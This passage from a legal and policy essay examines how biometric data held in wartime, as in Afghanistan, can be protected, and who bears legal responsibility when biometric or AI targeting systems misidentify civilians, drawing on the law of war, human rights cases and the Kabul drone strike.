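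The hackers entered on 9 November 2021 through a flaw that the ICRC had not yet patched, and the ICRC detected the breach 70 days later. It called the attack targeted because some of the code was written to run only on the ICRC's servers. It did not say who was responsible, and it reported no sign that anyone had published or traded the data.

The ICRC had encrypted the data, but this did not help because the intruders had disguised themselves as legitimate users and administrators, for whom the system decrypts records. Encryption protects a stolen disk much better than it protects a running system against someone with a valid login. The Taliban had similar access in any ministry whose staff they could order to log in. One Afghan judge said they made his court administrator hand over his password to the criminal case system.

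### What the law requires of whoever holds the data

No rule in the law of war deals specifically with keeping biometric data safe. Zwanenburg wrote after the fall of Kabul that states should discuss the use of biometrics in war before deciding whether they need new law. For now, any duty to protect the data has to come from general rules.

Asaf Lubin argues in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024) that the duty of constant care to spare civilians covers the gathering and storage of information that supports combat, and that it applies before, during and after the fighting. He also argues that the duty concerns more than physical damage, since Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, the parallel duty of the side under attack, refers to "dangers". Armies must regularly check the cards they keep on possible targets, because a weapons store may have become a kindergarten,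 and Lubin reads this requirement as an early rule on accurate data. His example of a breach is an occupier that collects extensive personal data, neglects basic cybersecurity and so causes a foreseeable leak. The unencrypted devices with a standard password closely resemble this example, although US forces in Afghanistan were not an occupying power by 2012.

Lubin quotes Michael Schmitt, another scholar of the law of war, who thinks it is uncertain what the duty means in concrete situations. The traditional reading covers only physical harm, so a leak that merely embarrasses people would not count.

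Much of this objection does not apply to the Afghan case. If an army loses a list of people who worked for it, and their enemies use the list to find and kill them, the harm is physical. A commander who foresees this has to take data security into account even on the narrow reading.

Two other limits on the duty of constant care seem more serious. The duty protects only civilians, and many of the people in the payroll records were soldiers, who are not civilians while they serve. Their relatives and guarantors were civilians, as were most interpreters. Lubin also limits the duty to information work that is close enough to combat. Using handheld scanners on patrol easily qualifies, but keeping a civil register for issuing identity cards probably doesn't.

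### Whether data is an object

The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects, but lawyers disagree about whether data counts as an object. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data was not an object because it is intangible. They relied partly on the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which describes an object as visible and tangible. A minority thought this view left too much unprotected, since deleting a country's pension records could hurt civilians more than bombing an empty office. Norway's military manual treats data as an object, while Denmark's generally does not.

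Whether data is an object is disputed. If it is, an army may not delete a civilian population register unless the register is a military objective. That protection would be valuable, but it would not have changed much in Afghanistan, where the danger came from the disclosure of people's data. An attack is an act of violence, and the Taliban could copy or search the records without damaging them.

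### Human rights and data protection duties

Human rights law deals with disclosure more directly. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. In 1988 the UN Human Rights Committee interpreted it as requiring governments to take effective measures to keep personal information from people not legally authorised to have it. The Committee also said that people should be able to find out which authorities hold files on them.

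Afghanistan is a party to the Covenant, so the duty bound the old government and still binds the state under Taliban rule. The United States is also a party but denies that the Covenant applies to its conduct abroad. Zwanenburg describes wide support for the view that it does apply to people under a state's effective control, such as detainees. The Committee goes further and includes people on whom a state's conduct has a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect. On that approach, the 2007 warning is important evidence that the American military could foresee the harm years before the withdrawal.

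Data protection law would be more specific, but hardly any of it applied. Human Rights Watch reports that Afghanistan had no data protection law in 2022. Some European Union members, such as the Netherlands, have passed national laws extending parts of the Union's data protection rules to military operations. Zwanenburg derives similar requirements from privacy law and data protection principles, and arguably from the law of war. Under these requirements, an army should store no more biometric data than its purpose needs, keep it no longer than necessary, and take all reasonably practicable measures against unauthorised access. When it scans someone only to compare him with a database, it should not routinely keep the new scan.

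### Encryption and remote wiping

Encryption is the cheapest of these measures, and it would have kept the eBay buyer from reading the data, provided the key could not be obtained from the device. A checkpoint scanner is harder to protect than an office laptop because it has to work offline, so it must carry whatever it needs to decrypt its own list. A Taliban fighter who captures the scanner and its operator may get both the list and the means to decrypt it. Each device should therefore hold only a short list of the people expected in the area, as the one at Sarenzai did, without details such as their employers.

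Remote wiping works only if a captured device connects to a network, so a captor can prevent it by keeping the device offline. A device that erases itself when it has not checked in for a set time avoids this problem, but the time limit is a compromise. Some Afghan records took 15 days or more to reach the central database, so a three-day limit would have erased the data on many remote patrols' scanners, while a 30-day limit would have given a captor up to a month to access it.

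The quickest way to delete a server database is to encrypt it and then destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. Someone must be able to destroy the key after the capital falls, so the means to do it must also exist abroad. This is a political problem because it would give a foreign donor the power to destroy another state's payroll or identity register. The United States may have done something like this with the Afghan payroll system, if the adviser's account is correct.

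Destroying the national identity register would also have hurt the people in it, who need their papers to travel, inherit property or prove who they are. It would have been better to separate data on occupation, tribe and religion in advance. A register doesn't need these details to match a fingerprint to a name, so the state could have erased them in 2021 with little loss to anyone.

### Shorter retention and data on a card

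The payroll system needed the fingerprints only of people it was paying, not of a man who had resigned five years earlier. Deleting records some months after a person's last payment would have removed those of many former soldiers before the Taliban arrived. One soldier, who left the army after losing friends in the Kunduz attack, told MIT Technology Review that a colleague had been promised the removal of his biometrics, but the soldier did not believe anyone could do it.

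Payroll staff could also have stored the fingerprint on a card that the soldier kept, as the ICRC does for aid. But the system was meant to catch invented soldiers, and cards alone are as poor at finding double enrolment in an army as in aid distribution. A separate database of fingerprints without names, used only to find duplicates, would largely serve that purpose. It would still be risky, since anyone with the database could use it to confirm that a captive had been in the army. Carrying a card is also dangerous where insurgents stop buses, though the soldier can destroy it.

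The surest safeguard is not to collect the data. In September 2026 the American research institute RAND warned that security biometrics and digital identity can become tools for targeting (Kimery, 2026, *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting*). On this view, security agencies should have to justify the need for such technology before they acquire it. That test would probably have allowed fingerprint checks for soldiers' pay, but it seems less likely to have allowed records of their uncles, village elders and favourite vegetables.

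### A plan for withdrawal

An army or donor that builds a biometric register during a war should decide at the start what will happen to the data if its side loses. The plan should list every device and server, name a person who can order deletion, and specify an event that would trigger it while there is still time, such as the fall of a provincial capital. Each device should be wiped and checked before it leaves service, but in 2023 the Pentagon still did not require proof of this. Foreign forces in Afghanistan had years to prepare for defeat, since the Taliban were gaining territory long before 2021.

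The plan should also specify who will warn the people in the records, and how to do so without exposing them further. People who know their fingerprints are in a captured payroll system can avoid the passport office and explain the danger when they ask for asylum. Human Rights Watch wrote to the US government, the European Union, the World Bank, the UN's migration agency and three companies to ask what they had done to protect the data and alert people. Only one company replied, and it did not allow publication of its answer.

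## Who answers for a wrong identification

Suppose that a camera at a checkpoint falsely matches a baker to a listed fighter. An officer interns him, and he is released 40 days later, when someone compares his fingerprints with the fighter's. Or suppose that a drone falsely matches a teacher to the commander of an armed group, and a colonel orders a strike that kills the teacher. In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane (2026) asks which state is accountable, for what and to whom, when software picks the target and civilians die. The officer, the colonel and the company that sold the software may also have to answer for the mistakes.

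The baker has a strong legal claim but very few places to bring it. Responsibility for the teacher's death depends mostly on what the colonel knew and checked, and the colonel's own army holds nearly all the evidence.

### When a mistake is a breach by the state

A state is responsible for everything its soldiers do as members of its armed forces, even when they disobey orders. This rule dates from the Hague Convention of 1907, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeats it. Under the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a claimant must show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke a rule of international law. A misidentified person therefore doesn't need to find out which soldier made the error, or whether the fault lay in the camera or the watchlist.

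His detention almost certainly broke a rule. A match cannot count as the serious security reasons that internment requires, and a prompt review with a fingerprint check would have freed him within days. Article 9(5) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives anyone unlawfully detained an enforceable right to compensation, even if no official was at fault.

The teacher's case is harder, because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule against attacking civilians. Some say it does, because the treaties state the rule without mentioning the attacker's state of mind. Others argue that "directing" an attack at civilians implies an intention to hit them. The little practice that exists favours the second view. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shells had destroyed civilian property but found no breach,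 because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had aimed at civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret the rule as requiring intent. The general law of state responsibility offers little help because it appears not to address mistakes of fact, a gap that Hernández Páez examines in *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* (2024).

*“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) discusses the international lawyer Marko Milanovic's distinction between reasonable and unreasonable honest mistakes. An unreasonable mistake breaches the law because the attacker must have neglected a feasible precaution, while a reasonable one probably does not. His example of an unreasonable mistake is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when an outdated map led the crew to believe they were hitting a Yugoslav supply office.

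An outdated watchlist is much like an outdated map. If the man whose photograph was on the drone had left the armed group years earlier, or if nobody had tested the software on images taken from the air, the state would probably be responsible for the teacher's death under either view. The dispute matters only if the colonel did everything feasible, such as using a strict match threshold and a second source of identification, and still killed the wrong man.

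If a mistaken killing was not unlawful, the victim's family may have no right to any money. Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021) explains that states generally owe reparation only for wrongful acts. Armies often make *ex gratia* payments, which admit no liability, and the amounts depend heavily on who the claimant is. The United States paid China 4.5 million dollars for the people killed and injured in its 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It paid 6,000 dollars to the family of each person killed in its 2015 strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan.

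Even a victim with a good claim usually depends on his own government to pursue it. Ukrainians may soon have another option, because in December 2025 more than 30 states signed a convention to create an International Claims Commission for Ukraine. The commission is meant to decide claims against Russia once 25 of those states have ratified the convention. People can already register claims for detention or the death of a close relative. The commission would not cover any other war.

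### When an ally supplied the data

The photograph that led to the baker's arrest might have come from another state. Under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and if the act would also be unlawful for the helping state to commit. According to the Commission's commentary, the helping state must also have meant to facilitate the wrongful act, a requirement some lawyers consider too strict.

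Zwanenburg applies this to biometrics. A state risks responsibility for a partner's breaches if it shares data for targeting with a partner that routinely ignores the targeting rules, or if it shares data to get a man detained and the partner then tortures him.

A false match alone rarely fits Article 16, because neither state knows he is the wrong man. The article becomes relevant when errors repeat. If the sharing state learns that its partner interns everybody who triggers an alert, it can no longer claim not to know what its data is used for. The duty to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions supports the same conclusion. Hathaway and Khan argue that a state aware of a partner's violations must try to stop them, and should withdraw its support if that fails.

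Some networks use what Zwanenburg and two colleagues call "ping and ring". One state sends a fingerprint or face to be checked against another's database and receives only a reference number and a contact. The two sides then talk if they want more information. This protects the data in the database, but the state answering the query may never learn what happened to the person whose data was checked.

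National courts have been reluctant to rule on their governments' help to foreign militaries. In June 2025 the High Court in London dismissed a challenge to Britain's supply of F-35 parts that could reach Israel, and held that the decision belonged to the government and Parliament. A court would probably dismiss a challenge to the sharing of fingerprints for the same reason.

### What the colonel must have been thinking

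A soldier commits a war crime only with a guilty state of mind, and courts have not agreed on which one. The table shows how the teacher's case would come out:

| The colonel's state of mind | War crime of attacking civilians? | Breach by the state? |
|---|---|---|
| He knew that the man was a civilian | Yes | Yes |
| He knew of a serious risk that the man was a civilian and accepted it (recklessness) | Yes under the case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal, no at the International Criminal Court | Yes |
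| He missed a risk that a careful commander would have seen (negligence) | No | Yes, of the duty to take precautions |
| He had checked, and had good reason to believe that this was the right man | No | Disputed |

The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies the strictest test of the accused's state of mind. Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires intent and knowledge, and defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused if it removes the required intent or knowledge. Hathaway and Khan conclude that even an unreasonable belief is a defence at this court if it is honest. In 2007 a panel of its judges held that accepting a risk could satisfy Article 30, but later rulings rejected this.

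In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", but that negligence is not enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross has long taken the same view. Hathaway and Khan argue that this remains the general law, and that the Rome Statute sets a higher bar only because the ICC is a court of last resort for the gravest crimes. Article 10 of the Statute supports their argument because it preserves other rules of international law. If they are right, national courts could convict a colonel for a reckless attack on civilians even where the ICC would have to acquit.

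Jens Ohlin, a criminal law scholar, objects that this goes too far. An attacker who bombs a barracks often knows that civilians nearby will die, and the law sometimes permits that. If accepting a risk to civilians counted as attacking them, every such strike would be a crime. Ohlin would prefer a separate offence of recklessly attacking civilians. His objection is weaker in a case of mistaken identity, because the teacher was the person the colonel aimed at. A court could apply the recklessness test only to the target's status and leave the rules on incidental deaths unchanged.

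Ordinary murder law may offer no defence for mistaking the target's identity. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence over the shooting down of flight MH17, although it accepted that the missile crew probably took the airliner for a military aircraft. The crew had still meant to kill the people on board. Soldiers who fight for a state in an international conflict are usually immune from such charges for lawful acts of war, but members of armed groups are not.

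### Who is guilty of unlawful confinement

The officer who interned the baker might be guilty of unlawful confinement, a grave breach of the Fourth Geneva Convention. The Rome Statute lists it as a war crime only in international conflicts, so the charge could apply to Russian detentions in Ukraine but not to American ones during the Afghan insurgency.

In the Čelebići appeal of 2001, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that working in an unlawful prison is not enough to make someone guilty of unlawful confinement. Those guilty are people who place a civilian in detention without reasonable grounds to think him a security risk, people with authority over the prison who accept him without knowing that such grounds exist, and people who can release him but keep him although they know there are none. A guard who only worked at the gate would not be guilty. An officer who ordered the internment because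 of a biometric match would have to explain why the match was a reasonable ground. The easiest person to convict would be a camp commander who read a fingerprint result clearing the detainee on the tenth day and did nothing until the fortieth.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he "should have known" about them and failed to act, a standard Hathaway and Khan compare to negligence. This command responsibility applies only if his forces committed a crime. If a colonel's staff honestly mistook a teacher for an enemy commander, they committed no crime, and the general above them is not liable under this article, however badly he ran the identification system.

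### A commander who knows the error rate

Lavender, an Israeli system that scores Palestinians by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, is the best-known military tool with a reported error rate. It does not identify people by their faces. Andersin, writing for the Lieber Institute, cites reports that it produced at least 37,000 targets in six weeks and was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean some 3,700 people. One source said he spent 20 seconds on each target. Andersin argues that if there was no way to detect mistakes, it was unlawful to keep using the system when civilian deaths were foreseeable.

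A prosecutor could argue that if each attack has a 10% chance of being aimed at a civilian, a commander who orders 44 attacks knows that at least one will be aimed at a civilian "in the ordinary course of events", because the chance of that is 99%. The defence would answer that the crime concerns a particular attack, and that in each one the commander thought the target was nine times as likely to be a fighter as not. It could add that human spotters make mistakes too, so every commander in a long war knows that some of his attacks will hit the wrong person, and the prosecutor's argument would make all of them criminals.

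The defence probably has the stronger argument at the ICC when errors are rare, but its case weakens as the error rate rises. In the earlier example of a drone searching 500 people for one man, 47% of alerts were correct in two of the four scenarios. A colonel who had been given that figure would have known that the man on his screen was more likely to be a stranger than the target, and could hardly claim to have believed otherwise. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, even a 10% error rate might be enough for liability if he skipped an easy further check.

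He may honestly have misunderstood the figure he was given. A false match rate of one in 10,000 sounds like near certainty, yet one of those 47% scenarios used that rate. Whether his mistake was reasonable depends on his training and on whether anyone told him what share of alerts had been correct. A court may be less lenient if he avoided asking than if he asked and got a wrong answer.

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that an accountability gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing gap for soldiers, whose honest mistakes also go unpunished. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the comparison is impossible because there are no statistics on human targeting errors, and because people and machines now make their errors together. States also have not agreed on what error rate would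 be unacceptable. Bo notes that, as of May 2025, no court had tried a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

### The Kabul strike

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 followed a misidentification that involved no biometrics. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. A strike cell in Qatar had intelligence that a man in a white Toyota Corolla would attack next, and it followed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, as he drove around the city. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children, the youngest aged two, according to CIVIC's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation*.

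The military defended the strike for more than two weeks before it admitted that it had killed only civilians. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then led a review. His team interviewed 29 people and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He called the strike an honest mistake and, according to CBS News, did not think it was "unreasonable" given the information the troops had. He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence.

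Said left any lesser punishment to the commanders. At a Pentagon briefing in December, the spokesman John Kirby confirmed that the two generals had recommended no punishment, only changes to procedure, most of them classified. The defence secretary accepted their recommendations. The Pentagon was then still working out how to pay the family.

Said attributed the error to the process rather than to any one person, a finding that Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes as "an aggregate process breakdown". Hathaway and Khan describe how the targeting staff can blame the commander's demands, the commander can blame the intelligence, and everybody can believe that somebody else was at fault. The same would be true of the teacher's death, with more people to blame, including the analyst who put the photograph on the list, the engineer who set the threshold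 and the operator who accepted the alert.

A face match would also make the colonel's mistake look more reasonable than the one in Kabul, because he could point to a match score. The strike cell had to infer that Ahmadi was a bomber from where he drove and what he loaded into his car, and outsiders could later show how weak that inference was. Confirmation bias, which Said blamed for the errors in Kabul, would affect the colonel in the same way.

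No international court has examined the strike. Afghanistan is a member of the ICC, but in September 2021 the prosecutor announced he would concentrate on crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State and give other parts of the investigation a lower priority.

### Human rights courts

A human rights court can hold a state responsible without finding any individual guilty, but only if the victim was within the state's jurisdiction. Detention meets this condition because the soldiers have the person in their power. In *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an Iraqi whom British troops seized in 2003 while looking for his brother. They screened him, decided he was a civilian who posed no threat and released him within days. The court found that he was within the UK's jurisdiction but that the UK had not breached his rights. Holding the baker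 for 40 days would be much harder to excuse.

Jurisdiction over attacks is more contested. Rosenzweig and Pacholska argue that a state has no human rights obligations towards people it attacks abroad in the "context of chaos" of active fighting, a phrase from the European court's 2021 judgment on the war between Russia and Georgia. In July 2025, however, the same court held Russia responsible for attacks across Ukraine, including those during active fighting. It reasoned that a state takes control over the people it attacks when it plans and carries out a sustained campaign to seize territory. The judgment weakens Rosenzweig and Pacholska's argument, published that January, but it may not apply to a single drone strike by a state that isn't trying to seize territory.

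The larger obstacle is that few of the armies discussed here answer to a human rights court. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. Israel and the United States were never parties to it, and neither lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee.

Where a court does have jurisdiction, it can also require an investigation. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz because he believed, partly on an informant's word, that the people around them were insurgents. Many were villagers collecting fuel. German prosecutors closed the case after concluding that he had not expected to kill civilians. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European court held that Germany had been obliged to investigate and had done so adequately. The duty to investigate therefore covers honest mistakes, but it does not guarantee the family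 a conviction.

The European Court of Human Rights' leading case on face recognition is *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which Zwanenburg also discusses. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this on social media, identified him and arrested him on the metro a few days later. Although the match was correct, the court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression, and awarded him 9,800 euros for the harm.

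The court's handling of proof may matter more for war. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of face recognition, the government neither confirmed nor denied that they had used it, and Glukhin had no way to prove that they had. The court accepted that they had, since nothing else explained how they found him so fast. A judge could reason the same way about a man like Abu Toha, whose full name soldiers in Gaza called out before he had shown anyone his identity card.

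### Companies

Regulators have fined Clearview AI for collecting images of people's faces, but not for a wrong match. France, Italy and Greece each fined it 20 million euros in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it 30.5 million in 2024. Clearview denies that European law applies to it. In October 2025, a British appeal tribunal hearing the dispute over a 7.5 million pound fine ruled that the data regulator could act against the company even though its customers were foreign police and security agencies.

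Zwanenburg explains that the European Union's data protection regulation does not in principle extend to military operations, and that the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Since February 2025 the Act has banned the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The ban covers a company that does this for police in the Union, but not one that does it only for an army. The Union's new product liability rules treat software as a product, but they apply only to products sold from 9 December 2026 and would do little to help the family of someone killed after a misidentification outside the Union's market.

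National courts usually refuse claims that arise from combat. American law bars suits against the government over the wartime combat activities of its forces, and an appeals court extended that protection in 2009 to contractors working under military command. The protection has limits, though, and in November 2024 a jury in Virginia ordered the contractor CACI to pay 42 million dollars to three Iraqis abused at Abu Ghraib prison. The company appealed. Israel's Supreme Court upheld a law in 2022 that stops residents of Gaza from suing the state at all. Germany's highest civil court held in 2016 that the families of those killed near Kunduz could not claim damages under German law, although the Constitutional Court later doubted that the exclusion should be so broad.

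The baker would have a better chance of compensation in Britain, where a judge awarded damages in 2017 to Iraqis whom British forces had unlawfully detained. Time limits and a doctrine that protects some acts of state abroad have since made such claims harder to win.

Public pressure has sometimes made companies act sooner than the law has. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. A supplier can do that only if it finds out what the customer is doing, and Amazon says it cannot see this.

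### Aid agencies

A family that loses its rations because of a false match has nobody to sue. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from all legal process unless it waives its immunity. In return, Section 29 requires the UN to provide a way of settling private claims. That obligation proved weak after UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010. The UN declared the victims' claims "not receivable", and a US appeals court ruled in 2016 that the UN was immune even though it had offered them no other way to settle their claims.

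Because aid agencies have legal immunity, a family whose scan failed can turn only to the agency's own hotline and help desk. Immunity has a good purpose, since a government like the Houthis' could otherwise drag aid agencies through its courts. It would be easier to defend if the agencies gave an independent ombudsman the power to restore rations and award back payments.

### Evidence that disappears

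All these routes depend on somebody discovering that the match was false. Rosenzweig and Pacholska know of no public information on the match threshold any army requires in battle. Without that information, a court can't tell whether a commander relied on a strict system or a loose one.

The best information on American targeting errors came from outside the military. Khan, a journalist, went to court to get more than 1,300 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian deaths, and visited more than 100 of the sites. She and Hathaway identify failings including incomplete strike logs, poor video and units that investigated themselves. No comparable set of records exists for biometric matches.

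A false match can also conceal who was killed. After the strike, the army would record the dead teacher under the name of the commander it was looking for and count him as an enemy killed. Unless the real commander turned up alive, nobody would have a reason to open an inquiry. The teacher's family would know that he was a teacher, but not that software had mistaken him for someone else. The baker survives and can complain, but he may never learn about the camera either.

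### What would help

If recklessness were a crime everywhere, a colonel who ignored an obvious doubt could be prosecuted. But Hathaway and Khan argue that more criminal liability for individuals would not reduce errors that come from faulty systems. They would emphasize the state's duty to correct a system that keeps failing. Blame may also fall on the person who presses the button, who is the easiest to find but may have had the least control. Bo sees a related danger in aviation cases, where courts and investigators kept blaming pilots after automation had taken over much of the flying.

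The most useful reform would be a protected record of every alert that leads to a detention or an attack. Somebody outside the unit must keep it, and it should include the evidence a judge would need to review an internment, the name of whoever reviewed the alert, and what happened to the person identified. It should exclude scans that match nobody, because logging them would create a register of everyone's movements.

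An army has a reason to resist counting its identification errors, because under current law its commanders are safer if they can plead ignorance of the error rate. Courts could change that by following *Glukhin* and drawing an adverse inference against a state that kept no record or won't produce it.

Compensation could be separated from blame. Under a 1972 treaty, a state pays for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless, and the Soviet Union paid Canada after a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite broke up over Canadian territory in 1978. A similar rule for misidentified civilians would spare the teacher's family having to prove what the colonel knew. States that dislike admitting error might accept such a rule more readily than a criminal trial, but they would still have to concede that the person killed was a civilian, which they often dispute.

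Recent rules on military AI fall far short of settling who answers for a wrong identification. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI that affirms human responsibility and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not sign. In August 2022, a year after a mistaken US drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon adopted a plan that included measures against misidentification and confirmation bias. In 2025 it moved to close the office in charge of the plan.
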